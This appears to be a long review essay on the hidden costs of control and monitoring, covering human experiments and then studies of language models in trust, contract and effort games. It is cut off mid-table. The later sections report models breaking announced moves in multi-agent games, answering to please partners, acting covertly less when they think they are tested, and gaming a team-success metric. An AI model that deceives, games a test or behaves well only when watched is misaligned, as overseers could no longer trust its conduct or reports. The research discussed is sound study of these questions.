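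Some monitoring may feel like support. *Call Me Educated* (2018) evaluates an education programme that used mobile phones to check on teachers and students. Teachers in villages that received calls were more likely to keep attendance logs and to pass a competency exam. Students in those villages were less likely to drop out, and the students who received calls had substantially higher test scores. The calls may have worked as monitoring, as reminders or as encouragement. A teacher who regularly hears from someone interested in her class may not feel distrusted, and Frey and Jegen's theory predicts that such attention can strengthen motivation.

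### Duties that nobody checks

In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder (2016) hired students to identify euro coins. They monitored only the quality of the work, but also recorded whether students were punctual and whether coins went missing. Monitoring improved quality only when mistakes carried harsh penalties. It substantially reduced punctuality whether the penalties were harsh or not. About 10 percent of the students stole coins, and monitoring did not affect the theft.

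Standard theory can explain some spillovers. An agent with limited time moves her effort to the duty that earns her money, and her other duties suffer even if she feels no resentment. This could explain the harsh version, where students made fewer mistakes and were less punctual. It doesn't fit the mild version well, because those students became less punctual without doing better work. Resentment fits both versions, and being late is an easy and fairly safe way to express it.

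An employer who used the mild version of monitoring would have had worse punctuality and no benefit. One who used the harsh version and looked only at mistakes would have concluded that monitoring worked. He might be right if an accurate list of coins matters more to him than receiving it on time.

Monitoring aimed at theft can reduce it. Lamar Pierce and two colleagues reported in 2015 that employee theft fell after firms introduced IT monitoring. Loss of initiative is harder to detect than theft, because employers cannot easily count the suggestions that workers don't make. Dickinson and Villeval cite interviews by the economist Truman Bewley in which managers and labour leaders described this loss as the risk of threatening workers.

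### A new limit in an existing job

Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control?*, looked for a hidden cost using a restriction they had deliberately made easy to evade. They hired 693 workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk, none of whom knew that the job was an experiment. Each worker declared whether each of 20 pictures from lacrosse matches was readable and, if she said it was, had to enter five pieces of information about it. She received a dollar for the set and was told that the employer would accept any work, so she could have declared all 20 pictures unreadable and still been paid.

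The employer then offered workers another dollar for another 20 pictures. For 350 workers the terms stayed the same. The other 343 were told that they could declare at most eight pictures unreadable, that a computer would check this, and that they would receive nothing if they exceeded the limit. Only two pictures in each set were unreadable, so the limit did not constrain honest workers, and dishonest workers could still get around it by calling a picture readable and typing in nonsense.

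This limit was a check with a penalty, like most control at work. Unlike Falk and Kosfeld's minimum, it did not remove any choices. The table shows how the average worker's results changed from the first set to the second. The error figures follow from the other two rows, because every picture counts as correct, skipped or wrong.

| Change from first to second set | No limit | Limit of eight |
|---|---|---|
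| Correct pictures | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| Readable pictures skipped | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Pictures with errors | +1.3 | +2.3 |

Performance fell in both groups, but by about 0.7 pictures more in the group with the limit, a loss of 5.5 percent compared with what those workers would have done without it (p < 0.01). The limit prevented about 0.3 skipped pictures per worker but added about one picture with errors. Even if workers made errors in every picture they would otherwise have skipped, most of the added errors must have been in pictures they would otherwise have got right.

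An employer who tracked only the number of skipped pictures would have seen an improvement. Herz and Zihlmann warn that firms may misread their own figures in this way, because the harm can appear in a step that nobody measures.

Under the limit, fewer workers did very well, but fewer also did very badly, so even this weak restriction may have disciplined some people.

### Motivated workers and difficult pictures

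Herz and Zihlmann used the time a worker spent on the first set as a sign of her motivation beyond pay, because she could have finished sooner and gone on to another paid job. The limit reduced output by 8.7 percent among the slower half of workers and had no significant effect among the faster half. This pattern is to be expected from Falk and Kosfeld's arithmetic, in which the hidden cost comes from people who were already doing more than they had to.

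The results are less clear with two other measures of motivation. Workers who had reopened the instructions during the first set did 9.6 percent worse under the limit, compared with 4.2 percent for the others. Those who played lacrosse or regularly watched it did 8.9 percent worse, compared with 4.7 percent for the others. On both measures, the less motivated workers also did significantly worse under the limit, and the difference between the groups was not significant at the 5 percent level. Time is also an imperfect measure, since a slow worker may be less skilled or less used to the task rather than more conscientious.

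The researchers also sorted the readable pictures into thirds, once by how often workers without the limit got them right and once by how long those workers took.

| Pictures | Correct pictures lost per worker | Loss in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | close to zero | not significant |
| Middle third | 0.30 | 8.3% |
| Hardest third | 0.26 | 20.5% |
| Quickest third | 0.16 | 3.0% |
| Middle third | 0.22 | 7.2% |
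| Slowest third | 0.29 | 12.7% |

The 20.5 percent loss on the hardest pictures is large partly because nobody got many of them right. The number of correct pictures fell by about as much in the middle third. When the pictures are sorted by how long they take, the drop does grow steadily. If workers have stopped caring, their work should suffer most on the slowest pictures, where they can save the most effort.

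Herz and Zihlmann noticed the effect of difficulty in a first trial with 203 workers in 2018. They registered it as a prediction before running a second trial with 490 workers in 2020. This makes it less likely that the pattern was due to chance, although the figures above combine both trials. In the second trial, 43 people dropped out after learning their terms, but similar numbers left each group. The AEA RCT Registry (2024), a public register of economic experiments, also records that dropping out was unrelated to the treatment and links to the data.

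The average loss can understate the damage if difficult work is worth more. Suppose the hardest third of the pictures are worth five dollars each to the employer and the rest are worth one dollar each. On the averages above, the limit would then reduce the value of the work by roughly 10 percent instead of 5.5. The average can also understate the damage when tasks depend on each other, because a firm gains little from nine easy parts of a machine if the difficult tenth part doesn't work. If the easy tasks matter most, the average would overstate the damage.

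Distrust is a plausible reason for the loss. Herz and Zihlmann cite a study by Adrian Chadi and colleagues in which call-centre workers saw a ban on smartphones as a sign of distrust. But Herz and Zihlmann's own experiment did not vary who imposed the limit, so it cannot rule out the "cognitive shift" that Houser and colleagues proposed. A worker whose pay depends on a rule may think only about how to satisfy it, even if she doesn't feel insulted.

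### When the results should carry over

Herz and Zihlmann deliberately used an ineffective restriction to isolate its harm. They expect that even moderately effective control would usually have a positive net effect, especially where one task can substitute for another. For example, an employer who also checked a few of the transcriptions and withheld payment for nonsense might have gained more from careless workers than he lost from careful ones.

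They also caution that their workers had first done the job without the limit. Adding a restriction to an existing job can make the worker wonder what has changed, as a wage cut does. Someone who joins a firm where the rule already exists has nothing earlier to compare it with. She may accept it as part of the job, much as the agents in Zurich accepted the minimum set by the rules of the game.

The workers who stay at a strict firm may also be those who mind control least. Herz and Zihlmann cite research by Chen Liang and colleagues showing that some workers accept lower pay to avoid being monitored. If such people avoid strict firms, the remaining employees will react mildly to control, and their employer may conclude that it does no harm. But when recruiting, the employer must offer higher wages or do without people who dislike being watched. In Sliwka's model, control can also help the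 employer by driving away selfish workers and improving the conduct of those who copy their colleagues.

Herz and Zihlmann's job lasted only about 14 minutes. In a longer job, a new limit might annoy people on the first day and become routine by the end of the month, or the resentment might spread as colleagues discuss it. Mechanical Turk workers also rarely know their employer. According to Frey's theory, this should make crowding out weaker than in an office where people have worked together for years, so a loss of 5.5 percent between strangers is somewhat surprising.

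### When software does the watching

Computers now do much of the monitoring that supervisors used to do. They can track clicks, take screenshots, assign jobs and impose penalties. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) cites three recent reviews of such monitoring, by Siegel and colleagues (2022), Ravid and colleagues (2023) and König (2025). The reviews found that it consistently increases stress, but none found that it consistently improves performance.

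An average effect near zero could mean that electronic monitoring does nothing, or that it helps in some jobs and harms in others. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite other reviews that support the second possibility. Performance tends to be better where monitoring has consequences and gives workers feedback, and worse where tasks are difficult or monitoring is intense. The result for difficult tasks agrees with Herz and Zihlmann's. But many of the studies use measures that nobody has properly validated, and few follow the same workers over time.

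Comparing monitored and unmonitored workers also does not show whether it matters that a machine is in charge. To test that, Strobel (2025) compared the same restriction imposed by a person and by a machine in a laboratory experiment. According to Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, employees had to reach a performance threshold to receive a bonus, and either a human manager or an automated process set the threshold. Employees chose significantly more effort when a human had set it.

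This result fits poorly with the idea that a threshold mainly conveys distrust, since a threshold set by a person should then have produced less effort. A threshold for a bonus may instead convey how much the manager hopes for. People who feel guilty about disappointing someone would work to meet that person's expectation, but they have no reason to feel guilty towards an automated process. However, the employees in Strobel's experiment met their manager only once and picked an effort level instead of doing any work.

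### A human and a random algorithm in Vienna

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling used a real task. They recruited participants online from a university subject pool in Vienna, nearly all of them students, and analysed the behaviour of 244 agents. Each agent had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 sliders to the exact middle of their scales. She and her principal each earned 12 points for every slider she placed correctly. Under control, she earned nothing unless she placed a minimum number, but the principal still received his points.

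For 115 agents, the principal decided each round whether to impose the minimum, and for the other 129 an algorithm decided on the principal's behalf. The algorithm chose at random, but agents knew only that an algorithm would decide. The minimum was 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group. Agents had placed about 23 on average in a practice round, so a minimum of 4 restricted almost nobody and one of 26 was hard for about half of them. Each pair stayed together for five rounds.

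The next table compares the average number of sliders placed over the five rounds with the number placed by agents whom a human principal left free.

| Who decided | Left free | Controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 0 | +2.4 |
| Algorithm | +2.1 | +2.3 |

Agents did significantly better when a human principal controlled them, by 2.4 sliders on an average of about 28, although Dorner and Fellner-Röhling had predicted that control would reduce performance. Control by the algorithm made no difference. The height of the minimum did not matter in either case.

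They conclude that human control motivates people in a way that algorithmic control does not. But the controlled agents in the table performed equally well whoever had decided, which suggests a different reading. The agents whom a human left free stand out because they placed fewer sliders than everyone else. In the Amherst laboratory, agents had given more when the principal chose to leave them free than when a third party did.

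Both readings are uncertain. In the practice round, before any control was imposed, the agents who later faced the algorithm had already placed 1.7 more sliders than those who later faced a human. This could account for most of the 2.1 in the table. The human principals also chose whom to control, and a principal who had seen that his agent was slow might have left her uncontrolled to spare her the risk of earning nothing. The researchers had planned in advance to analyse the first round, when principals had no such experience, and control had no significant effect in that round. Even over all five rounds, the difference between the reactions to human and algorithmic control is just short of the usual level of significance (p = 0.058).

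The payments also made a hidden cost unlikely. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, an agent who gave less kept more for herself. But in Vienna, an agent who placed one fewer slider to spite her principal lost 12 points of her own, so many people who felt insulted would still have kept working.

Such people could express their feelings at less expense in a later trust game, which each agent played as the sender with the same principal as the receiver. Controlled agents were more likely to send nothing, whether the principal or the algorithm had decided to control them. Among those who sent something, the amounts did not differ significantly. But only 23 of the 240 agents in this analysis sent nothing, so the first finding depends on very few people.

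### Does a machine's restriction still signal distrust?

The agents' opinions differed more than their work did. They rated how kind it was to control them, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Minimum | Control by the principal | Control by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sliders | 54.8 | 71.2 |
| 13 sliders | 51.1 | 55.2 |
| 26 sliders | 50.0 | 38.1 |

Agents gave both the algorithm and the human principal ratings of about 80 for leaving them free. When a minimum was imposed, the algorithm's ratings fell steeply as the minimum rose, while the principal's hardly changed. Agents apparently judged the algorithm by how high a minimum it set. They found the principal's control fairly unkind even when the minimum required almost nothing of them, as one would expect if they minded the decision itself. In Zurich, too, most of the damage seemed to come from the principal's decision to control at all.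 Dorner and Fellner-Röhling had not planned the comparison between algorithm and principal, and the groups were small, but the difference at a minimum of 4 is significant (p = 0.03).

Agents also reported less motivation when a human controlled them (3.4 on a five-point scale) than when a human left them free (4.0). With the algorithm, motivation was 3.8 in both cases. Yet the agents who reported losing motivation under human control performed better under it. The questionnaires in Jena and Trento had shown a similar mismatch between what people said about control and how it affected the principal's earnings.

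A restriction therefore seems to convey less distrust when a machine decides on it, as most explanations of the hidden cost predict. The machine has no opinion of the agent for her to resent, and a random choice gives her no information about how other people behave. Social ties may matter too. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite an experiment by Gerhard Riener and Simon Wiederhold in which even weak monitoring reduced effort between people with social ties, which an agent does not have with a random number generator. Machines that resemble people may lose this advantage. Kai Chi Yam and colleagues reported in 2022 that workers are more spiteful towards robot supervisors that seem more human.

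Studies of real workplaces are less favourable to automated control. They describe workers who resent losing autonomy, cannot see how the software reaches its decisions, and feel that their employer has reduced them to data. A survey of workers on online platforms found that they trusted the platform less because it did not seem to care about them, but more because it gave them flexibility and kept human managers from interfering.

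The principal in Vienna could not influence the random algorithm, so agents had no reason to blame him for its decisions. In a firm, a manager buys the software, chooses what it records and sets the limits it enforces. This difference matters for distrust because workers may feel insulted by his decision to install the software, even if they feel nothing about the software itself. Software that singles out one worker because of her record could also seem more personal than a rule for the whole staff. Neither Strobel's comparison nor the one in Vienna tests whether workers react in these ways, because that would require principals who choose whether to hand control to a machine.

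## How language models behave in trust and contract games

In Vienna, software took over one of the principal's decisions, but researchers have also had language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play whole games that economists designed for people. A language model learns from a huge amount of text how to continue the text it receives. A model set up to make decisions or carry out tasks is called an AI agent. If such agents respond to trust and contracts as people do, the human experiments may help predict how they would respond to control.

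### How researchers run the games

Researchers write the rules of the game in a prompt (the text the model receives), and the model replies with an amount. No money changes hands. Because a model's answers vary, they repeat the request, often hundreds of times.

Unlike answers from 600 people, 600 answers from one model give a precise average for that model but little evidence about a different model or the next version of the same one. Companies replace their models every few months, so the age of each model matters.

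### What models send and return

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, which Google has since renamed Gemini. They used the versions available on the companies' websites between November 2023 and January 2024. The sender had 12 points and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12, and the receiver got three times that amount. The receiver also started with 12 points and could return any part of the total. The human figures for comparison came from an earlier laboratory experiment with 82 women.

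In a single game, the models and the women all sent about half their points on average, but the models returned more. The table gives returns as a share of everything the receiver held, including her own 12 points. The last two columns show how many percentage points more she returned when the sender sent 10 percentage points more. Some games had exactly six rounds, while others could end early on the roll of a die.

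| Receiver | Returned, single game | Returned, first of six rounds | Response to more trust, six rounds | Response to more trust, die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 17% | 34% | +3.2 | – |
| ChatGPT-4 | 32% | 51% | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Bard | about 27% | 17% | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| Claude | 23% | 21% | +1.0 | +0.6 |

If a sender gives up 8 points, the receiver has 36. At the average rates for a single game, a woman would return about 6 points, Claude about 8 and ChatGPT-4 between 11 and 12. By this measure, the models were more trustworthy than the women.

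But the models hardly responded to being trusted. Women returned more to senders who had trusted them more, and as senders they sent about 14 percentage points more after a return that was 10 points higher. As a sender, Claude sent about 2 points less after such a return. As a receiver, Bard returned slightly more when it was trusted more, but it returned less when a die could end the game. Ou and colleagues conclude that the models' reactions to the other player were random rather than stable. Like the online receivers in Mayo and colleagues' experiment, the models returned points, but not clearly because someone had trusted them.

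The experiment may have made reciprocity harder to detect. The researchers asked a model to play several games against itself in each request, so the same model played both the person who trusts and the person who responds. An AI agent might react differently to a separate player.

### How much depends on the instructions

Ou and colleagues also told the models to play as selfish or unselfish people. In a single game, ChatGPT-4 sent 23 percent of its points when playing a selfish person and 73 percent when playing an unselfish one, while Claude sent 20 and 87 percent. Changing the role affected the results about 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the model.

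A single word can have a similar effect. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025), several models played ten rounds as senders. They had $10 each round. Whatever they sent was tripled, and a simple program acting as the receiver returned none, half or all of it. The models knew how many rounds were left and how much the receiver had returned on average. The table shows the final earnings of two models from January 2025 as a share of the most they could have earned.

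| Model and assigned goal | Receiver returns nothing | Returns half | Returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, profit-maximising | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| o3-mini, helpful | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| o3-mini, risk-seeking | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1, profit-maximising | 93% | 90% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, helpful | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1, risk-seeking | 57% | 99% | 98% |

A sender who never sends anything ends with $100. That is the most a sender can get from a receiver who returns nothing, but only two thirds of the $150 possible with one who returns half, and one third of the $300 possible with one who returns everything. As a profit-maximiser, o3-mini came close to these figures, and the slightly older o1-mini matched them exactly. As a risk-seeker, o3-mini sent all its money even to a receiver who never returned any.

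Li and colleagues attribute the profit-maximisers' failure to short-sighted reasoning. In one transcript, o1-mini described the ten-round game as a one-shot game and gave the textbook argument for sending nothing. DeepSeek-R1 began with the same argument but then considered sending a small amount to test the receiver. Without such a test, a sender cannot learn whether a receiver is trustworthy.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between two OpenAI models. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated too much and responded little to incentives, while o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff.

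Models' behavior also depends on the game. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five AI agents that announced their moves before making them but were free to make different ones. The models were Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were both less than a year old.

| Model | Fewest announcements broken | Most announcements broken |
|---|---|---|
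| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

Breaking an announcement sometimes left everyone better off. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, for example, Llama's agents announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. A single model's rate of broken announcements ranged from 0 to 62 percent across games, so one game cannot establish that a model is trustworthy.

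### Expectations and stated trust

A model's own conduct is different from its predictions of how others will behave. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) measured these predictions in 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. They showed a model what five earlier receivers had returned and asked what share the next one would return. They then generated five new receivers from its answer, asked again, and continued for 30 steps. Because five examples are weak evidence, the starting figures gradually lost influence, and the answers settled around the model's prior expectation.

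In Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, human receivers returned 37.2 percent of the tripled amount on average. The returns predicted by GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, came closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns. Yan and colleagues treat these predictions as a measure of the models' own trustworthiness. To support this, they had GPT-4.1 play the receiver. Its predictions matched its own returns with a typical error of 0.119, compared with 0.127 for a prediction based on the human figures. That difference is too small to show that a model that predicts low returns would itself return less.

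A model's reports about its own trust can also be misleading. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, studied conversations between two copies of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3, all now about two years old. They tried to build trust through friendly conversation, a prewritten script or an instruction saying that the two had worked together for a long time. They then measured the model's trust with a questionnaire about trust between partners, investment games and a test of how easily its partner could persuade it.

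After friendly conversation, GPT-4o and Gemini reported more trust in their partner on a questionnaire, while DeepSeek's answers barely changed. All the methods of building trust made models easier to persuade, even when the arguments stayed the same. The questionnaire scores were either barely correlated or strongly negatively correlated with the other measures. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the models were partly answering to please their partner.

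### Choosing and playing contracts

In Fehr, Klein and Schmidt's experiment, most human principals preferred a voluntary bonus to an enforceable fine. Samuel Kirshner, Yiwen Pan and Jason Xianghua Wu studied how language models choose contracts in *The AI agent's dilemma* (2025). According to a summary by Yao, Yang and colleagues in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the models chose enforceable incentive contracts where people often chose bonuses. Models that reason at length before answering relied on enforceable contracts even more.

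This choice could be sensible if the other side is also a model. In the earlier example, where good work cost 20 points and the promised bonus was 60, a selfish agent works only if she expects more than a third of principals to pay. If every principal is a model that pays only what it has to, the promised bonus won't motivate anyone to work.

Yao and colleagues' own experiment suggests that some AI agents do behave this way. It used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both among the newest models. A seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Because nobody else wants the product, the buyer can offer almost nothing once the seller has spent the money, and the seller still does better by accepting. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

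An option to buy at $15,000 can solve this problem. The buyer uses the option only if the seller has adapted the product, so a seller who adapts it recovers the cost. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and then make a lower offer, a selfish seller loses this protection. The table shows how often sellers adapted the product. The human figures come from an experiment that Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz published in 2011, which used the same numbers, but in euros instead of thousands of dollars.

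| Contract | Selfish prediction | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Do not adapt | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price | Do not adapt | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option, no later offer allowed | Adapt | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option, later offer allowed | Do not adapt | 67.2% | 0% |

Many human sellers took the risk of trusting the buyer, but no model sellers did. Trusting would have lost them money, because the buyer models would not have reciprocated. When Yao and colleagues told buyer models that the seller had already adapted the product, none offered more than $1,000 for it.

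When Yao and colleagues removed the instruction to maximise profit from the prompts, sellers adapted the product in exactly the same cases. So the assigned goal mattered much less here than it had for o3-mini. However, the models were still playing companies in a business deal, and they might have behaved differently if the prompt had described two friends.

### When a model may know the answer already

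Economists have been publishing results from trust games for 30 years, so a language model's training data, the text from which it learned, may include them. Ou and colleagues hoped that a model could not easily take its answers from that data, but their models sent about half their points, roughly the average in published human experiments. Yan and colleagues' prompt asked the model to imagine that it was a behavioural economics researcher, which might have led it to repeat the figure from Johnson and Mislin.

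A model that sends nothing in a trust game may have calculated that this pays best, or it may have recalled the solution from a textbook. To distinguish the two, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers so that the familiar answer became wrong. They lowered the option price until the buyer would use the option even for an unadapted product, so a seller who adapted the product would only waste money. None of the 48 sellers in these games adapted it, so the models were not just following a rule that options protect investment.

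A second version, in which adapting would secure the sale at a loss, tested the decision in only nine games, all with Claude as the seller. No option price could reverse the selfish prediction when later offers were allowed, so this check did not cover the most striking difference from people.

Mistakes can also look like generosity, as Engelmann and Ortmann pointed out about human workers. In another part of the experiment, a buyer chose how much to invest and then offered a price, and a program accepted any offer of at least $500. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol always offered exactly $500, while two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, often offered more. When the researchers explained how the program would react, Haiku stopped overpaying and Luna's overpayments fell by about half. Much of the smaller models' apparent generosity therefore came from misunderstanding the game.

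### Effort that helps a teammate

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave several models released earlier that year a chance to help a partner at a loss to themselves. Two AI agents each choose from their own list, which contains a hidden unsafe option. An agent cannot discover the unsafe option on its own list. It can pay to discover the one on its partner's list and post a warning, but it must also give up a small job worth 0.35 points.

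In one version, a program played the partner, and looking for the unsafe option guaranteed that the team would succeed. Success was worth 1 point to the team, of which the agent received a share *α*. If looking costs *k*, the agent gains *α* and loses 0.35 + *k*, so a selfish agent looks only when

*α* > 0.35 + *k*

At a cost of 0.10, for example, the agent needs a share of more than 45 percent, although looking always benefits the team. The table shows how often three models looked when looking would lower their earnings by 0.05 points, leave them unchanged or raise them by 0.05 points.

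| Model | Lose 0.05 | No difference | Gain 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | almost 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron followed their own payoff closely, while other models gave up points to help. Across all decisions where looking left the agent worse off, Claude Opus 4.8 still looked 46 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 looked 98 percent of the time. Both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In explaining their choices, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner from making an unsafe choice.

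Fable did not keep this up in the full game, where both players were AI agents. There it looked 56 percent of the time when looking was free, 6 percent when it cost 0.15 and never when it cost 0.40. One possible reason is that looking no longer guaranteed success, because the partner had to cooperate too. The model's behavior in either version was a poor guide to its behavior in the other.

Good results can also hide a loss of effort. Malenfant used a program that repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions to raise its score. With the new instructions, Muse Spark 1.1 almost stopped looking for the unsafe option, yet its team's success rate rose from 22 to 100 percent. Its instructions were to treat the most attractive option as the unsafe one, which happened to be true in this game. When Malenfant removed that pattern, success fell to 12.5 percent.

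### Imaginary stakes and effort without work

A person who gives up points in a laboratory game goes home with less money, but a model loses nothing by naming a higher amount. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a contract is an incentive only if it can affect how the AI agent chooses. Some models in Malenfant's game clearly responded to the stated payoffs. This shows that they could apply the numbers in the prompt, but not that they would make the same choice if it had effects outside the game.

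Effort is even harder to translate. In the gift-exchange game, a worker who picks a higher effort level does no extra work but gives up some money. A model that writes "5" instead of "1" does no extra work either, and it loses no money. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) comes closer to real effort by treating it as a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes and produces. However, the researchers trained their AI agent to maximize its payoff under the contract, so it had no goodwill that control could reduce.

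Token count is also a poor measure of diligence. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that models use far more tokens at higher effort settings, even on tasks they also solve at lower ones. On such tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna cost more than four times as much with reasoning off as on its low setting, because it needed about four times as many steps. A better test would measure the quality of real work under different restrictions.

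### The missing control experiment

None of these studies tests a language model in Falk and Kosfeld's game, or compares a minimum chosen by the principal with one imposed by the rules. Yao and colleagues do not mention such an experiment in their review of related work either. The contracts in their experiment restrict what a buyer can do, but the experimenters assigned them, so neither player could take a contract as a sign of the other's distrust.

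A researcher could easily run this experiment by telling one group of AI agents that the principal had decided to impose a minimum of 10 and another group that the rules required it, then comparing what they gave. The result would be harder to interpret, because a model that gave less to the controlling principal might be reacting to his decision or reproducing the well-known result from Zurich. Yao and colleagues could detect recall because their new numbers changed the most profitable answer. In the control game, a selfish agent gives the least she can whatever the numbers are, so changing them would not show whether a model's control aversion came from its training data. The researcher would have to disguise the game as an unfamiliar task and check whether the two groups still gave different amounts.

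## Whether restricting or monitoring an AI agent could carry a hidden cost

Without a version of Falk and Kosfeld's game for AI agents, the best available approach is to ask whether the conditions behind the human result also hold for software. Control costs a principal more than it earns him when five things are true:

- The agent does more than anyone enforces, and can stop doing so.
- The agent knows about the restriction.
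- The agent takes it as the principal's own choice and as a sign of distrust.
- The agent can do less without the principal noticing.
- The work the agent withholds is worth more than the bad conduct the control prevents.

Researchers have tested parts of this list on language models, mostly while studying something else.

### Work beyond what anyone enforces

A model that writes a good essay when a passable one would do gives more than the minimum, though it loses nothing by doing so. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested what makes the quality of such work rise or fall. Seven models wrote essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. Each model did the same task under two different prompts, and a panel of language models picked the better version without seeing the prompts. If the prompts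 made no difference, each version would win half the time.

| Prompt | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Plea to work hard | No plea | 76.8% |
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high | Winning funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% |

The models could evidently do better work than they did by default, and they did worse work for a harmful cause even when they did not refuse. So models can do better than the minimum, and that extra quality can be lost. But the quality of their work did not depend on whether they would get an outcome they consistently chose in other tests. The researchers picked harmful causes that developers probably train models to avoid, so the drop looks more like a partial refusal than like a worker protecting her own interests.

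Other experiments suggest that a model's effort varies with its preferences. In an exploratory test in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to choose tasks and then do them. They chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. Neither experiment restricted the models, so neither shows that a restriction would reduce their effort.

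### Telling an AI agent about its budget

An agent can resent a restriction only if it knows the restriction exists. Companies often limit the number of tokens an AI agent may use on a job, and they can do so without telling the agent, by stopping it when it reaches the limit. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses this to separate the effect of a limit from the effect of knowing about it.

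Their AI agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. The agent had to repair 136 short Python programs, and after each attempt it saw only how many hidden tests the program had passed. The cap allowed about two attempts. Each percentage below is the share of 544 runs in which the agent solved the task.

| What the AI agent was told | No cap enforced | Cap enforced |
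|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 53.5% |
| An unrelated sentence | not tested | 60.7% |
| The size of the budget | 76.5% | 57.9% |

The silent cap reduced success by 20 points. This drop cannot be a hidden cost of control, because the agent was not told about the cap and ran out of attempts. But the cap also reduced tokens per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179.

Success was 4.4 points higher with the cap announced than without the announcement (top and bottom rows), but this doesn't show that announcing the cap helped, because an unrelated sentence describing the task as one of a batch of automated evaluations raised success by 7.2 points. Compared with that sentence, announcing the cap lowered success by 2.8 points, which could be due to chance (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −6.2 to +0.7). With a tighter cap that allowed about one attempt, the drop was 4.2 points, which was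 barely significant even without correcting for the number of comparisons.

Both falls are in the direction that control aversion would produce, but they are small. An agent that knew its budget also used about as many tokens per run as one that had read the unrelated sentence (609 and 602), so it does not seem to have reduced its effort. A budget shows little about what the principal thinks of the agent, since companies also limit spending by people they trust. The experiment therefore tests how an agent reacts to knowing about a restriction, but provides little evidence about how it reacts to distrust. Larger models may react differently.

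It does show how easily a researcher could mistake the effect of extra text for control aversion. An experiment that adds "your principal has decided to restrict you" to one prompt and nothing to the other would measure the combined effect of the restriction and the extra sentence. The second prompt needs a neutral sentence of similar length. Even that sentence may not be neutral. Nabi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs mentioned evaluation, which may have changed the agent's behaviour.

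### Behaviour under perceived testing

Models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internals of six downloadable models from four families and found that all of them distinguished evaluation from real use at some stage of processing. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) proposes the name "Synthetic Hawthorne Effect" for a change in a model's behaviour when its prompt mentions observation. The name comes from the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to act differently when someone is watching.

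In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that models were less likely to act covertly when their written reasoning showed that they thought they were being tested. This is a disciplining effect of monitoring, the opposite of a hidden cost. The models resemble the "rational cheater" that Nagin and colleagues looked for in a call centre, who behaves well as long as she expects to be checked. If AI agents behave this way, a principal should monitor them more and worry about the work he does not see.

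Such behaviour also makes a hidden cost harder to measure. Suppose an AI agent works carefully under a restriction during a trial because it concludes that it is being tested. The researcher would find no hidden cost, even if the same restriction made the agent's everyday work worse.

### Trust and threats in the prompt

People in the control game complained of distrust. The closest comparison for AI agents is *Trust Over Fear*, in which the independent researcher WUJI (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, nine debugging tasks based on real faults in a program. One version of the prompt contained only the task, a second threatened to replace the agent if it failed to excel, and a third described it as a trusted collaborator. WUJI counted the steps the agent took and the faults it found that the task had not mentioned, which is a reasonable measure of work beyond the minimum. WUJI then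 averaged these counts over five runs of all nine tasks.

| Prompt | Steps | Unmentioned faults found |
|---|---|---|
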